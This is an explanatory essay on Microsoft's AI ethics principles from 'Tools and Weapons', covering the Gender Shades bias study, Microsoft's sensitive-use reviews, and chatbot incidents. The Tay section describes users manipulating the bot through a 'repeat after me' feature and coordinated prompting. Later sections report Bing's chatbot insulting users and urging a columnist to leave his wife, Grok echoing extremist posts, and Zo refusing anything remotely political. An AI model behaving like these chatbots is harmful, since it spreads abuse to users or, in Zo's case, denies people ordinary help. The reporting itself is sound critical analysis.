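# Smith and Browne on AI ethics: asking what computers should do

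## What do Smith and Browne argue, and what are the six principles?

"Don't ask what computers can do, ask what they should do" is the title of the chapter on artificial intelligence (AI) and ethics in Smith and Browne's *Tools and Weapons*, a book about how digital technology helps and harms societies. Penguin Press published it in September 2019 with a foreword by Bill Gates. Brad Smith, a lawyer, is Microsoft's president and vice chair. Carol Ann Browne joined the company in 2010. When the book came out, she was its senior director of external relations and executive communications, and she later became Smith's chief of staff. A paperback with three new chapters followed in 2021, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft President Brad Smith warns U.S. repeating key Sept. 11 mistake*. Microsoft says the new material covers subjects including cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and the pandemic.

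Smith summed up the thesis of *Tools and Weapons* in a Microsoft Research podcast (2020), saying that technology companies need to do more and governments need to move faster. The interfaith organization AI and Faith reported in its review of the book that Smith considers AI the field most in need of both.

### The argument

Smith and Browne begin from the observation that people now alive are the first in history to create machines that can make decisions previously only people could make. Smith (2023) repeated this observation from the book in his foreword to *India's AI Opportunity*, a Microsoft policy paper. For example, a bank's software can estimate whether a customer will repay a loan, and a hospital's can estimate which patients need a bed. Earlier computers followed routines that a programmer had written in advance, so a person still made the judgment.

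Once machines can make judgments, technical ability no longer settles what people should build. Replacing a clerk's arithmetic with a calculator requires no theory of ethics, but a program that ranks job applicants raises the questions of whether its ranking is fair and whether a program should make this choice at all. In the 2020 interview, Smith said that people have to ask what kinds of decisions they want machines to make. According to Microsoft's *5 takeaways from Brad Smith's speech at the RISE conference*, he had told an audience in Hong Kong in July 2018 that AI was "posing for computers every ethical question that has existed for people".

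Somebody has to decide what machines should do, and Smith conceded early that the people who build them have no special claim to the job. He and Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI and research group, wrote the foreword to the company's *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book on AI and society. They said that the creators of AI know best how it works but do not necessarily know what part it should play in society. They wanted engineers to learn more of the liberal arts, and they raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for programmers.

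Finally, Smith and Browne divide the duty between companies and governments. They argue that companies must take on responsibility whether or not a law requires it, a lesson Smith draws from Microsoft's antitrust battles two decades earlier. But they write in the book's conclusion that no major industry has successfully regulated everything about itself since the start of the industrial revolution. They also argue that democracies should not leave the future to technology executives, because shareholders' boards, not the public, choose them. Voluntary ethics binds only those who accept it, and Smith told his Hong Kong audience that only a new generation of laws could hold everyone to some ethical standard.

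Smith's emphasis on timing shifted. In January 2018, he and Shum wanted the technology to mature first, followed by a consensus on principles, then best practices, and only then legislation. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but less than two decades. In the conclusion of *Tools and Weapons*, Smith and Browne write that the greatest risk is that governments will be too slow. Chuck Cosson, a former Microsoft employee, admired the book but thought some of its remedies were bland. He objected in *Tool Without A Handle* that Smith and Browne at times treat coming together to work on a problem as if it were the solution. The objection has some force here, since saying that companies and governments share a duty doesn't settle which of them decides a given case.

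The question in the chapter's title is older than the book. "Ultimately the question is not only what computers can do," Smith and Shum wrote in the 2018 foreword, before turning to what computers should do. The line appears again in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence*, a blog post about a visit Smith made to Berlin. Smith also used it in a lecture at Princeton University on March 2, 2018, according to Princeton CITP's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a live blog from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The 2019 title is blunter because it drops "not only". Smith cannot have meant that people should stop asking what computers can do, as the title literally implies, because in the same Princeton lecture he spoke with enthusiasm about AI in medicine, farming and the study of medieval documents.

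### The six principles

*The Future Computed* is also the source of Microsoft's six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Smith and Shum released it on January 17, 2018, and said their teams had written everything after the foreword. The principles reappear in *Tools and Weapons*, and Microsoft later turned them into requirements for its product teams in an internal document, the Responsible AI Standard.

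Fairness means that an AI system should treat people in similar situations alike, with the same medical advice for the same symptoms and the same loan recommendation for the same finances. Microsoft describes several causes of unfairness. The training data may leave people out, so that a system trained only on adults' faces misreads children's. The data may also reflect old prejudice. A hiring program trained on public employment records could learn that most software developers are men, and favor men as a result. People can also misuse an accurate result. Suppose a program gives each of 100 loan applicants a 70% chance of default. About 30 of them would repay, but a loan officer who reads the score as "bad risk" turns all 100 away.

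### The Gender Shades study

Within weeks of the release of *The Future Computed*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) published *Gender Shades*, which measured how far Microsoft's own software fell short on fairness. They tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru listed her affiliation as Microsoft Research.

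The existing collections of test photographs were badly skewed. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So the researchers assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and with populations toward opposite ends of the range of skin color. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification of skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and ran the services in April and May 2017. These were the shares of faces that each service misclassified:

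| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's service was the best of the three, with an overall accuracy of 93.7%, but its errors were unevenly distributed. It got about 80 of the 1,270 faces wrong, and roughly 56 of those were darker-skinned women, who made up only about a fifth of the collection.

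The African portraits were on the whole less uniform than the European ones, and poor photographs might have explained the result, so the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin color alone caused the errors, because darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data. They also expected worse results on everyday photographs, because parliamentary portraits are easy to classify.

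In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the services on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies in the first study had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. At Microsoft, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to about 1.5. Two companies not in the first study did far worse. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. Publicly naming the first three companies probably helped, but Amazon and Kairos have no earlier scores on these portraits, so nobody can compare their rate of improvement with Microsoft's. A company could also have tuned its product to this kind of portrait without making it much better at faces in general.

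All of this is now history and concerns only guesses about a person's sex. Recognizing a particular individual is a separate task, and progress on one does not automatically carry over to the other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs to check an identity, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a paper about bias in image generators, cites that evaluation as evidence of a systemic problem that can't be attributed to any single model.

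More recent figures come from Britain, where police search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software, and in December 2025 the Home Office admitted that it was biased. At a lower accuracy setting, it produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, and the rate for black women was particularly high. There is no sign that Microsoft supplied this system. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office said it had since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, which suggests that large disparities are now avoidable. Whether a system in use has them depends on the supplier, the task, the setting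 and the customer. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that police forces had successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

Researchers now also measure bias in newer kinds of AI. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) introduces a test for models that take in both images and text. The researchers show a model 5,010 faces, ask about 100 personality traits, and count it as bias if the chance of a "yes" varies with the gender, race, age or skin tone of the person pictured.

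### Safety, privacy, inclusiveness and transparency

Microsoft defines a reliable and safe system as one that performs consistently in normal conditions, in unexpected ones and under attack. The company had experienced such an attack in 2016, when Twitter users led its chatbot Tay to post racist messages. *The Future Computed* gives the example of a system that researchers developed to help decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. The system detected in the records that patients with asthma died less often than others. The correlation was real, but it existed because doctors, knowing the danger, treated asthma patients faster and more thoroughly. A hospital that blindly followed the pattern might have sent home patients whom prompt care was keeping alive. Microsoft concludes that people who know the subject must monitor such systems both during development and afterward.

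The privacy and security principle requires a system to comply with privacy law, let people choose how others use their data, and protect that data from theft. InnerEye, a Microsoft research project that outlines tumors on medical scans so that doctors can aim radiation at them, is an example. Its researchers removed all information identifying the patients from the hundreds of scans they used to train the software.

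Inclusiveness means designing for the whole range of human needs, and Smith has singled out the billion people with a disability. His usual example is Seeing AI, a free phone app that describes a blind user's surroundings aloud. It reads signs and menus, counts money, and recognizes products by their barcodes. An engineer who lost his sight at age seven helped develop it. By July 2018, people had used it more than four million times.

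Transparency means that people can understand how a system works when it helps to make decisions about their lives. Microsoft wants designers to describe the key elements of a system as fully as they can, and to consider whether a simpler model would do. It does not equate transparency with publishing an algorithm, since a reader can learn very little from the inner workings of a deep neural network. The three companies in Gender Shades fell short of this principle in 2017. None disclosed what data it had trained its classifier on or reported accuracy on a standard test, and Microsoft conceded in its documentation only that its results "may not always be 100% precise". Buolamwini and Gebru proposed a stricter rule for this kind of software, that companies publish the demographic make-up of the training and test data. An outsider can more easily check whether a company has done that than whether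 it has described a system clearly.

### Accountability as the bedrock

Microsoft uses "accountability" to mean that the people who design and deploy AI systems must answer for how those systems operate. It wants people to remain primarily accountable for any consequential decision that an AI system informs, so a loan officer who refuses a customer cannot blame the system's score. The principle gets only four sentences under its own heading in *The Future Computed*, mostly about borrowing good practice from fields such as health care and about internal review boards such as Microsoft's Aether committee.

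Smith still ranks accountability above the other principles. In 2018 Microsoft described transparency and accountability together as the foundation of the other four. By 2020 Smith was calling accountability alone "the bedrock of them all", and he used the same word in 2023. He argues that machines must be accountable to people, and that the people who make them must be accountable to everyone else. Without that second requirement, the other five principles are only promises a company makes about itself. In January 2018 Microsoft had a fairness principle and a classifier that, in its most recent outside test, had misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. The principle gave outsiders no way to discover this or press for a fix. Buolamwini and Gebru did both by measuring the failure and naming the company. Smith adds that designers cannot be accountable unless their decisions are subject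 to the rule of law.

Smith opened two policy papers in 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI* and the one on India, with the chapter's title, followed by the book's remark that "this may be one of the defining questions of our generation". A reader naturally takes "this" to mean the question of what computers should do. In the passage from the book that AI and Faith quote, however, the remark follows the question of whether computers will stay accountable to people, and their designers to everyone else. Smith seems to treat the two as one question, but they differ, because a person can be accountable for a system that nobody should have built.

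### Whether to build and how to build

Read plainly, the title is about whether a computer should do a given thing at all. Most of the principles concern how to build something somebody has already decided to build. A fair version of the software in Gender Shades would label men and women equally well at every skin tone, and Microsoft had come close to that by August 2018. But better accuracy doesn't settle whether anyone should sell software that guesses a stranger's sex from a photograph, or what a shop or a police force may do with the guess. A harder case would be a government that orders a system to pick out demonstrators in a crowd. Engineers could make it equally accurate for every ethnic group, secure against hackers, lawful under local privacy rules and thoroughly documented, with a named official in charge. The system would satisfy nearly all the principles on a literal reading,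 but many people would still say nobody should build it.

Smith and Browne recount that the prospect of US immigration authorities using Microsoft's face recognition led employees to protest and executives to take up the matter. In December 2018, Microsoft responded with a separate set of principles for face recognition. According to Cosson, the book's proposals include limits on government surveillance and conspicuous notice to the people whom the cameras scan. Microsoft probably wouldn't have needed separate principles if its general ones had been enough to determine which uses to refuse.

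Smith and Browne have a good reply, and part of it is in the details of *The Future Computed*. Under reliability, Microsoft wants people to decide how and when to deploy a system and whether to keep using it. Under fairness, it wants subject experts to take part in deployment decisions, and under accountability, it gives review boards a say in both development and deployment. On this reading, asking how to build a system can lead to a decision not to release it, because a team should not release a system it cannot make safe or fair enough for its purpose. For example, developers who could not correct what the pneumonia model had wrongly learned about asthma would have good reason to keep the model out of hospitals.

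The rest of the reply concerns who has the right to decide. "No one elected us," Smith writes of the idea that technology companies should police the government's use of face recognition. If he is right, a company's list of principles ought to be modest. Engineers follow principles on how to build, legislatures limit what anyone may build or use, and accountability makes the engineers answerable to the legislatures. This is a reasonable division of labor once a legislature has acted. Until then, the company still has to choose whether to sell, and the six principles mostly set conditions for selling and give few reasons to refuse. Cosson observed after the book's release that setting limits on face recognition had largely fallen to private companies, including Microsoft, and that legislation to codify those limits did not look likely.

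## What went wrong with Tay, and what lesson did the authors draw?

Tay was Microsoft's attempt to repeat the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. XiaoIce had the persona of a teenage girl, and people talked to it mostly for company. It told jokes, recited poetry and commented on photographs of users' dogs. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes from their book, Smith and Browne write that people typically spent 15 to 20 minutes with it, talking about "their day, problems, hopes, and dreams".

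Estimates of XiaoIce's audience vary widely. In March 2016, Microsoft put it at 40 million people. Fortune (2016) reported the same month that XiaoIce was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. The communication scholars Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, gave 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations, while GeekWire, retelling Smith and Browne's book, gives six million users. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things, since a person can follow an account without talking to it.

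Tay ran on XiaoIce's technology. The software stored conversational exchanges, searched them for similar situations, and ranked the possible replies. This works to the extent that small talk is repetitive, and the XiaoIce team claimed that its stored scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations. For Tay, Microsoft used anonymized public data and material from improvisational comedians, and chose the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. The bot was also supposed to keep learning from the people it talked to. "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets," Microsoft wrote in Tay's Twitter profile.

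### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on the morning of Wednesday, March 23, 2016. Users soon moved from small talk to race and politics to see what the bot would say. Within hours it was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and insulting Zoe Quinn, a game designer already targeted by the online harassment campaign Gamergate. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their conversations with Tay and explained how to make it repeat racist statements. Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets and then took the bot offline.

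Tay was online for 16 hours according to Neff and Nagy and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), but for "a little more than a day" according to GeekWire's retelling of the book. Neff and Nagy count about 93,000 tweets and New America more than 96,000. Over 16 hours, either count works out to about 100 tweets a minute, too many for Microsoft's staff to have checked by hand.

Microsoft initially blamed users, with a spokesperson on Thursday attributing the tweets to "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday, March 25, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published an apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that his colleagues had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions.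 He said they had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He still described a coordinated attack by a subset of people, but he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter. The bot tweeted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, sending repetitive messages to more than 200,000 followers, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust*. Microsoft took it down again.

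### Dictated or learned?

Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. Public Radio Tulsa (2016) reported that Microsoft also declined to tell the broadcaster NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm.

Much of the evidence points to Tay's "repeat after me" feature, which let users dictate any sentence for Tay to post as its own. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blogger who looked through tens of thousands of the tweets concluded that almost all of the objectionable ones were dictated. Users then circulated screenshots of only the last line, which made it look as if Tay had formed an opinion. The blogger relied partly on Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, who argued that Tay used rules from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, and that poor quality checks had left the repeat function in. Microsoft never confirmed this. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is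 not publicly known whether the function was built in or learned.

Tay also made offensive statements that users hadn't dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". According to New America, the software could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with words from its training material and conversations, without any knowledge of the event. Tay had no ideology, which made it easy to steer.

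The lesson for Microsoft depends on how the tweets came about. If users dictated nearly all of them, Tay's failure had little to do with AI. Someone left an input unguarded, and a hostile tester could have found it in an hour. If Tay learned them, the problem was harder to fix, because the product was meant to learn from strangers. Both seem to have happened, with dictation producing most of the tweets.

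Lee's description of the testing suggests how Microsoft missed the problem. The stress tests were "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", so they were better suited to finding out whether friendly users would enjoy the chatbot than what hostile users could do with it. Caroline Sinders, who designed and tested chatbot software for a living, also found gaps in the filtering. In *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016), she wrote that Microsoft had prepared careful replies about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a police officer put him in a chokehold, but had none for terms such as "rape" or "domestic violence".

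### The two lessons in the book

Smith and Browne begin the story in *Tools and Weapons* with an email from Taylor Swift's lawyers, who objected that the name Tay falsely linked the singer with the chatbot. GeekWire reports that Smith drew two lessons from the bot's failure, about cross-cultural norms and the need for stronger AI safeguards. Gizmodo adds that he treated the affair as an example of "differing cultural practices" in the United States and China.

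The cultural lesson fits Microsoft's original idea of Tay, which Lee had described as a test of whether a bot like XiaoIce would be as captivating "in a radically different cultural environment". Similar software produced very different results in the two countries, so something about the surroundings must have mattered.

But censorship may explain much of the difference. Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, whom the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes at length, pointed out that nobody could have taught XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because censors would have deleted the messages. Users who risk losing their accounts also watch what they type. Neff and Nagy note that the Chinese networks are less public than Twitter, which makes pranks less rewarding. In 2017, XiaoIce reportedly disappeared from the messaging service WeChat after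 criticizing the Chinese government, and it came back refusing to talk about politics, according to Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*. At least part of the apparent difference in taste between the two publics came from who was moderating them. The Chinese state did much of the moderation around XiaoIce, and Microsoft would have to do more of it itself on Twitter.

The lesson about safeguards is better, but several critics at the time thought the mistake was made earlier. Sinders called it a design flaw that users could teach the bot racism, and she held its makers responsible. She also considered it a large oversight to put a talking product on Twitter, given the site's history of harassment, especially of women. Quinn said that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar said in Business Insider's *Here's why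 Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist* that any product manager knows users push things to the limit. Reason (2016) doubted the claim of coordination. It allowed that some of the users might have been working together but thought people needed no organizing to post provocations at a chatbot.

The public was slower to blame Microsoft. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay from different users and found two main reactions. Some people saw the bot as a victim corrupted by human nastiness, and others saw it as a threat and a sign of machines out of control. Neither reaction focused much on the engineers who built Tay or the managers who chose where to release it.

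In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016), a writer on AI law, considered who should be responsible for such a system. He had some sympathy for the designers, because rules of politeness vary too much with the situation and the culture for anyone to program them all in advance, and a system that can't learn bad things may not learn good ones either. But he saw several problems with putting most of the blame on the people who "taught" it. It may be impossible to trace where a system learned something. Thousands of people may each have contributed a little, and it would seem unfair to hold any one of them liable for the total. Some may have taught it something bad without meaning to, or without knowing that it was learning from them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

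Lee's defense was that a company cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so it has to develop AI with many people and often in public. This is partly true, but it justifies only testing with the public at some stage, not letting a bot publish to all of Twitter on its first day. Microsoft could have tested Tay with a few thousand invited users, or made its replies visible only to the person typing.

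Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closer to the critics' position than Lee had. At the London launch of his own book in 2017, he said that the companies that make AI are responsible for controlling it. IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* quoted him as saying, "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility." Smith's call for stronger safeguards is consistent with that, but it is still a lesson about how to build a chatbot. Sinders was asking whether this one belonged on Twitter at all, which is much nearer to the question in Smith and Browne's chapter title.

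### What Microsoft changed

IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* reports that Microsoft had few internal procedures for governing AI before Tay. It traces the company's later policies to an article Nadella published three months after the failure. The Aether committee followed in 2017. Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office of Responsible AI, told IT Pro in 2020 that Microsoft had once focused heavily on what its technology could do and was now also trying to tell customers about its limitations. Tay was probably one of several reasons for these changes, since the whole industry was drawing up AI principles in those years.

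The most direct response was another chatbot, Zo. Microsoft introduced it on the messaging app Kik in December 2016, though Gizmodo dates it to 2018. Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics, race and religion. The Hustle's *Why, though?* recounts that the news site Quartz thought this went too far, because Zo refused to discuss anything with even a remote political connotation. Such a rule protects the company's reputation, but it means Zo responds to a teenager who mentions her own religion much as it would to a troll.

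Microsoft faced a harder test on February 7, 2023, when it opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. It prepared more thoroughly than it had for Tay. It assigned people to provoke harmful answers before the release, and it admitted users gradually from a waiting list. It had also been testing earlier versions of a Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, with users in India since late 2020. The company had received one warning before the preview, when a user complained on its support forum in November 2022 that Sydney was misbehaving.

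Within days of the launch, users published conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, argued about what year it was or described them as threats. In a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On February 15 Microsoft explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions, users could provoke the chatbot into a tone the company had not intended. Two days later Microsoft limited people to five questions per session and 50 per day, but soon began to relax the limits. Fortune (2023) later wrote mildly of "mixed results for early users".

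Microsoft had learned a good deal since 2016. The Bing chatbot answered people one at a time and did not post publicly, and users' conversations did not retrain it on the spot, so nobody could corrupt it for everyone else as they had Tay. Microsoft also kept the product running with a restriction aimed at the cause. But the failure appeared when people kept talking to the chatbot, without any ingenious attack, and a tester could have done the same. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. Lee had made much the same defense of Tay seven years earlier. The argument was weaker the second time, because Microsoft now had Tay to learn from and a complaint from one of its own users.

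Other companies have repeated Tay's failure more closely. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI apologized and said that a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. The update had also restored old instructions to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Grok imitated users without a "repeat after me" command because xAI's own instructions encouraged it.

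## How does Microsoft's internal review work, and can it say no?

A company that wants to stop a product like Tay before its release needs someone who can examine it and has the authority to hold it back. Microsoft first gave part of that job to Aether, its internal advisory committee on AI ethics. Brad Smith founded the committee with Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Horvitz has chaired it, according to the page *Aether Committee* on his website. The committee's members work at Microsoft in research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. Its name first stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and by 2020 Microsoft had added the word "effects".

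Aether did much of its work in smaller groups. *Our approach to responsible AI* (2020) lists groups on sensitive uses, bias, the explanation of AI reasoning, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. Some of them built software, such as Fairlearn, which developers use to look for bias. The sensitive-uses group took its hardest cases to the full Aether committee. When a case raised a question that nobody had settled, the committee advised Microsoft's senior leadership, often by presenting several options and their trade-offs, and the executives made the decision.

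Microsoft's accounts differ on when its internal review began. Horvitz and the 2020 document date the Aether committee to 2016, but a timeline in Microsoft's *Governing AI* puts it in 2017. Horvitz also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so he and Smith probably set it up late in 2016 and it started work a few months later. The accounts also give three starting dates for the program that reviews sensitive uses. Horvitz writes that a working group proposed the criteria in 2017. The main text of *Governing AI* says the program started under Aether in 2018, and Smith's foreword to the same document says 2019. These dates most likely refer to the criteria, the first reviews, and the program's move to a permanent office.

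### How a case goes through review

A Microsoft team must report an AI system for review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, for example their immigration status, a criminal case against them, or their access to credit, work, housing or health care
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination

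Horvitz's website describes the definition as "remarkably stable", although the version there covers only systems with a "significant probability" of such effects. The wording Microsoft published in 2023 covers more systems, at least on paper. Including misuse also matters. Microsoft built Tay for small talk, for example, so a reviewer would have seen a risk of psychological injury only by asking what hostile strangers might do with it.

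Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI, which has run the program since 2019, sort the incoming reports and review each case with the people building the product. They start from the team's impact assessment, which describes what the system is for, how it will solve the problem, and whom it will affect besides the customer. They consult experts elsewhere in the company when needed. New or especially consequential cases go to the Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members include engineers, lawyers, researchers and human rights specialists.

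Reviewers have also compared new cases with earlier ones, building up a body of precedent. This helps because no list of rules could cover every product in advance. At the end of a review, they set requirements for the project, on top of the rules that apply to all of Microsoft's AI systems. They can also advise against going ahead.

### The police cameras

The best-known refusal involved a California police department that wanted to run real-time face recognition on the body and dashboard cameras of officers on patrol. Smith said in 2019 that Microsoft had turned down the sale, and Microsoft later attributed the decision to its sensitive-use review.

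Microsoft has not published the case file, but the request plainly meets all three criteria. A false match could affect a driver's legal position by leading to an arrest. It could also lead to injury if an officer wrongly believes he has stopped a violent fugitive and draws his gun. The cameras would scan everyone who passed, including people on their way to a demonstration, so the system affects privacy and freedom of movement and assembly. If its errors fell mostly on one ethnic group, as they did with many face recognition algorithms at the time, it would also discriminate.

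Meeting the criteria only sends a case to review. Microsoft gives two reasons for the refusal itself. The first is that face recognition works less well in an uncontrolled environment such as a street. The second is that society needed to discuss this use and legislators needed to pass laws on it. Better software would not have removed the second reason, so in this case Microsoft's reviewers did ask what a computer should do, which is the question in the title of Smith and Browne's chapter.

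Microsoft refused the police department's plan as "premature", so it could agree to the plan once the software improves and a law exists. The department also remained free to ask another supplier. Microsoft writes that it has declined other projects after review, but *Governing AI* names only this one.

### Conditions on a sale

In most of the cases Microsoft has described, reviewers approved the product with conditions. Custom Neural Voice, for example, creates a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real person's. It can preserve the voice of a patient who is about to lose the ability to speak, but a fraudster could also use it to impersonate someone. After several reviews, Microsoft required customers to apply for access and state their purpose, and required the person whose voice is copied to consent and actively participate. The reviews also led to a wider policy of limiting access to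 riskier services. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the policy covers face recognition, which government agencies can use only if they meet strict criteria.

Another case was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The main danger was a draft that did not match the doctor's findings. Microsoft keeps the feature off until the radiologist asks for it, and no draft can enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and approved it. More than 100 radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with only minor edits. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the drafts were good or busy doctors were not reading them closely.

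More recent cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft made generally available in June 2026, can send emails and manage calendars. It needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft can also reject one use of a product it sells. It set Copilot Cowork to refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

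Some uses are ruled out from the start. The Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of restricted uses. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, defines these loosely as uses subject to specific restrictions. The 2026 report is firmer about AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies, saying that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed". Microsoft added entries to the list to match the practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. Legislators had already made the decision in those cases, and Microsoft had to make sure its staff followed it.

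### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

The Aether advisory committee helped set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and Natasha Crampton, who had been the committee's chief counsel, came to lead it. The Office took over Aether's reviews of sensitive uses and made them a regular company procedure with its own staff. It also sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, and works on public policy.

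Aether kept its advisory role and turned to new technologies. It assembles experts from across the company for studies that last weeks or months. These experts examined early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and advised the product teams months before the public could use either. A 2019 Aether project on proving where photographs and videos came from contributed to Content Credentials, now a widely supported standard for labeling media.

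The Office and Aether's experts also wrote the Responsible AI Standard. It breaks each of the six principles into goals, lists the steps a team must take to reach each goal, and points to tools that can help. For example, one goal is to minimize the time it takes to fix predictable or known failures. To meet it, the team must repeatedly attack its own system to find possible harms, measure how often each one occurs, and then apply and test remedies. It is hard for a reviewer to check whether a system is "reliable and safe," but the reviewer can ask to see the results of this work.

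Microsoft has also changed the Standard after outsiders found a failure. An academic study showed that speech-to-text software made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft consulted a sociolinguist, collected more varied speech, and then added steps to the Standard to make teams provide a similar quality of service to different demographic groups. The company already had a fairness principle, but it added this requirement only after the study prompted it to, much as Gender Shades had prompted it to improve its face software.

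Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. In the year to mid-2026, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild it again. The new version has separate chapters for AI that Microsoft develops and for applications it gets from others. It also separates core requirements from those for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations, so that Microsoft can update one part without rewriting the rest.

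### How much work the reviewers do

Microsoft processed more than 600 sensitive-use cases between July 2019 and May 2023, including almost 150 in the last 11 months of that period. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, with more than 450 in the final year. The monthly average rose from about 14 cases to about 38. Over 30% of the latest cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

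New generative AI products and features go through a separate process. Teams submitted more than 1,300 of them for expert guidance in 2024, and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. To handle the volume, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions, and software assigns requirements based on the level of risk. This saves time on routine releases, but it works only if employees answer accurately and the questions cover the most important risks.

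Staff numbers are harder to interpret. Crampton wrote in a 2023 Microsoft blog post that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later the company put the total at 400, more than half of them full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The increase included existing employees as well as new hires.

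In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was unimpressed by the 400. It treated them as roughly 300 full-time positions and compared that with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. By those figures, at most about 4% of the AI workforce was working on responsibility. The calculation is rough, and nobody has established what the right percentage would be, but it is a useful correction because the 400 includes people who do this work for only part of their time. Microsoft gives no updated staff total in its 2026 report, so outsiders can't tell whether staffing has kept up with the number of cases.

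### Are the principles too vague?

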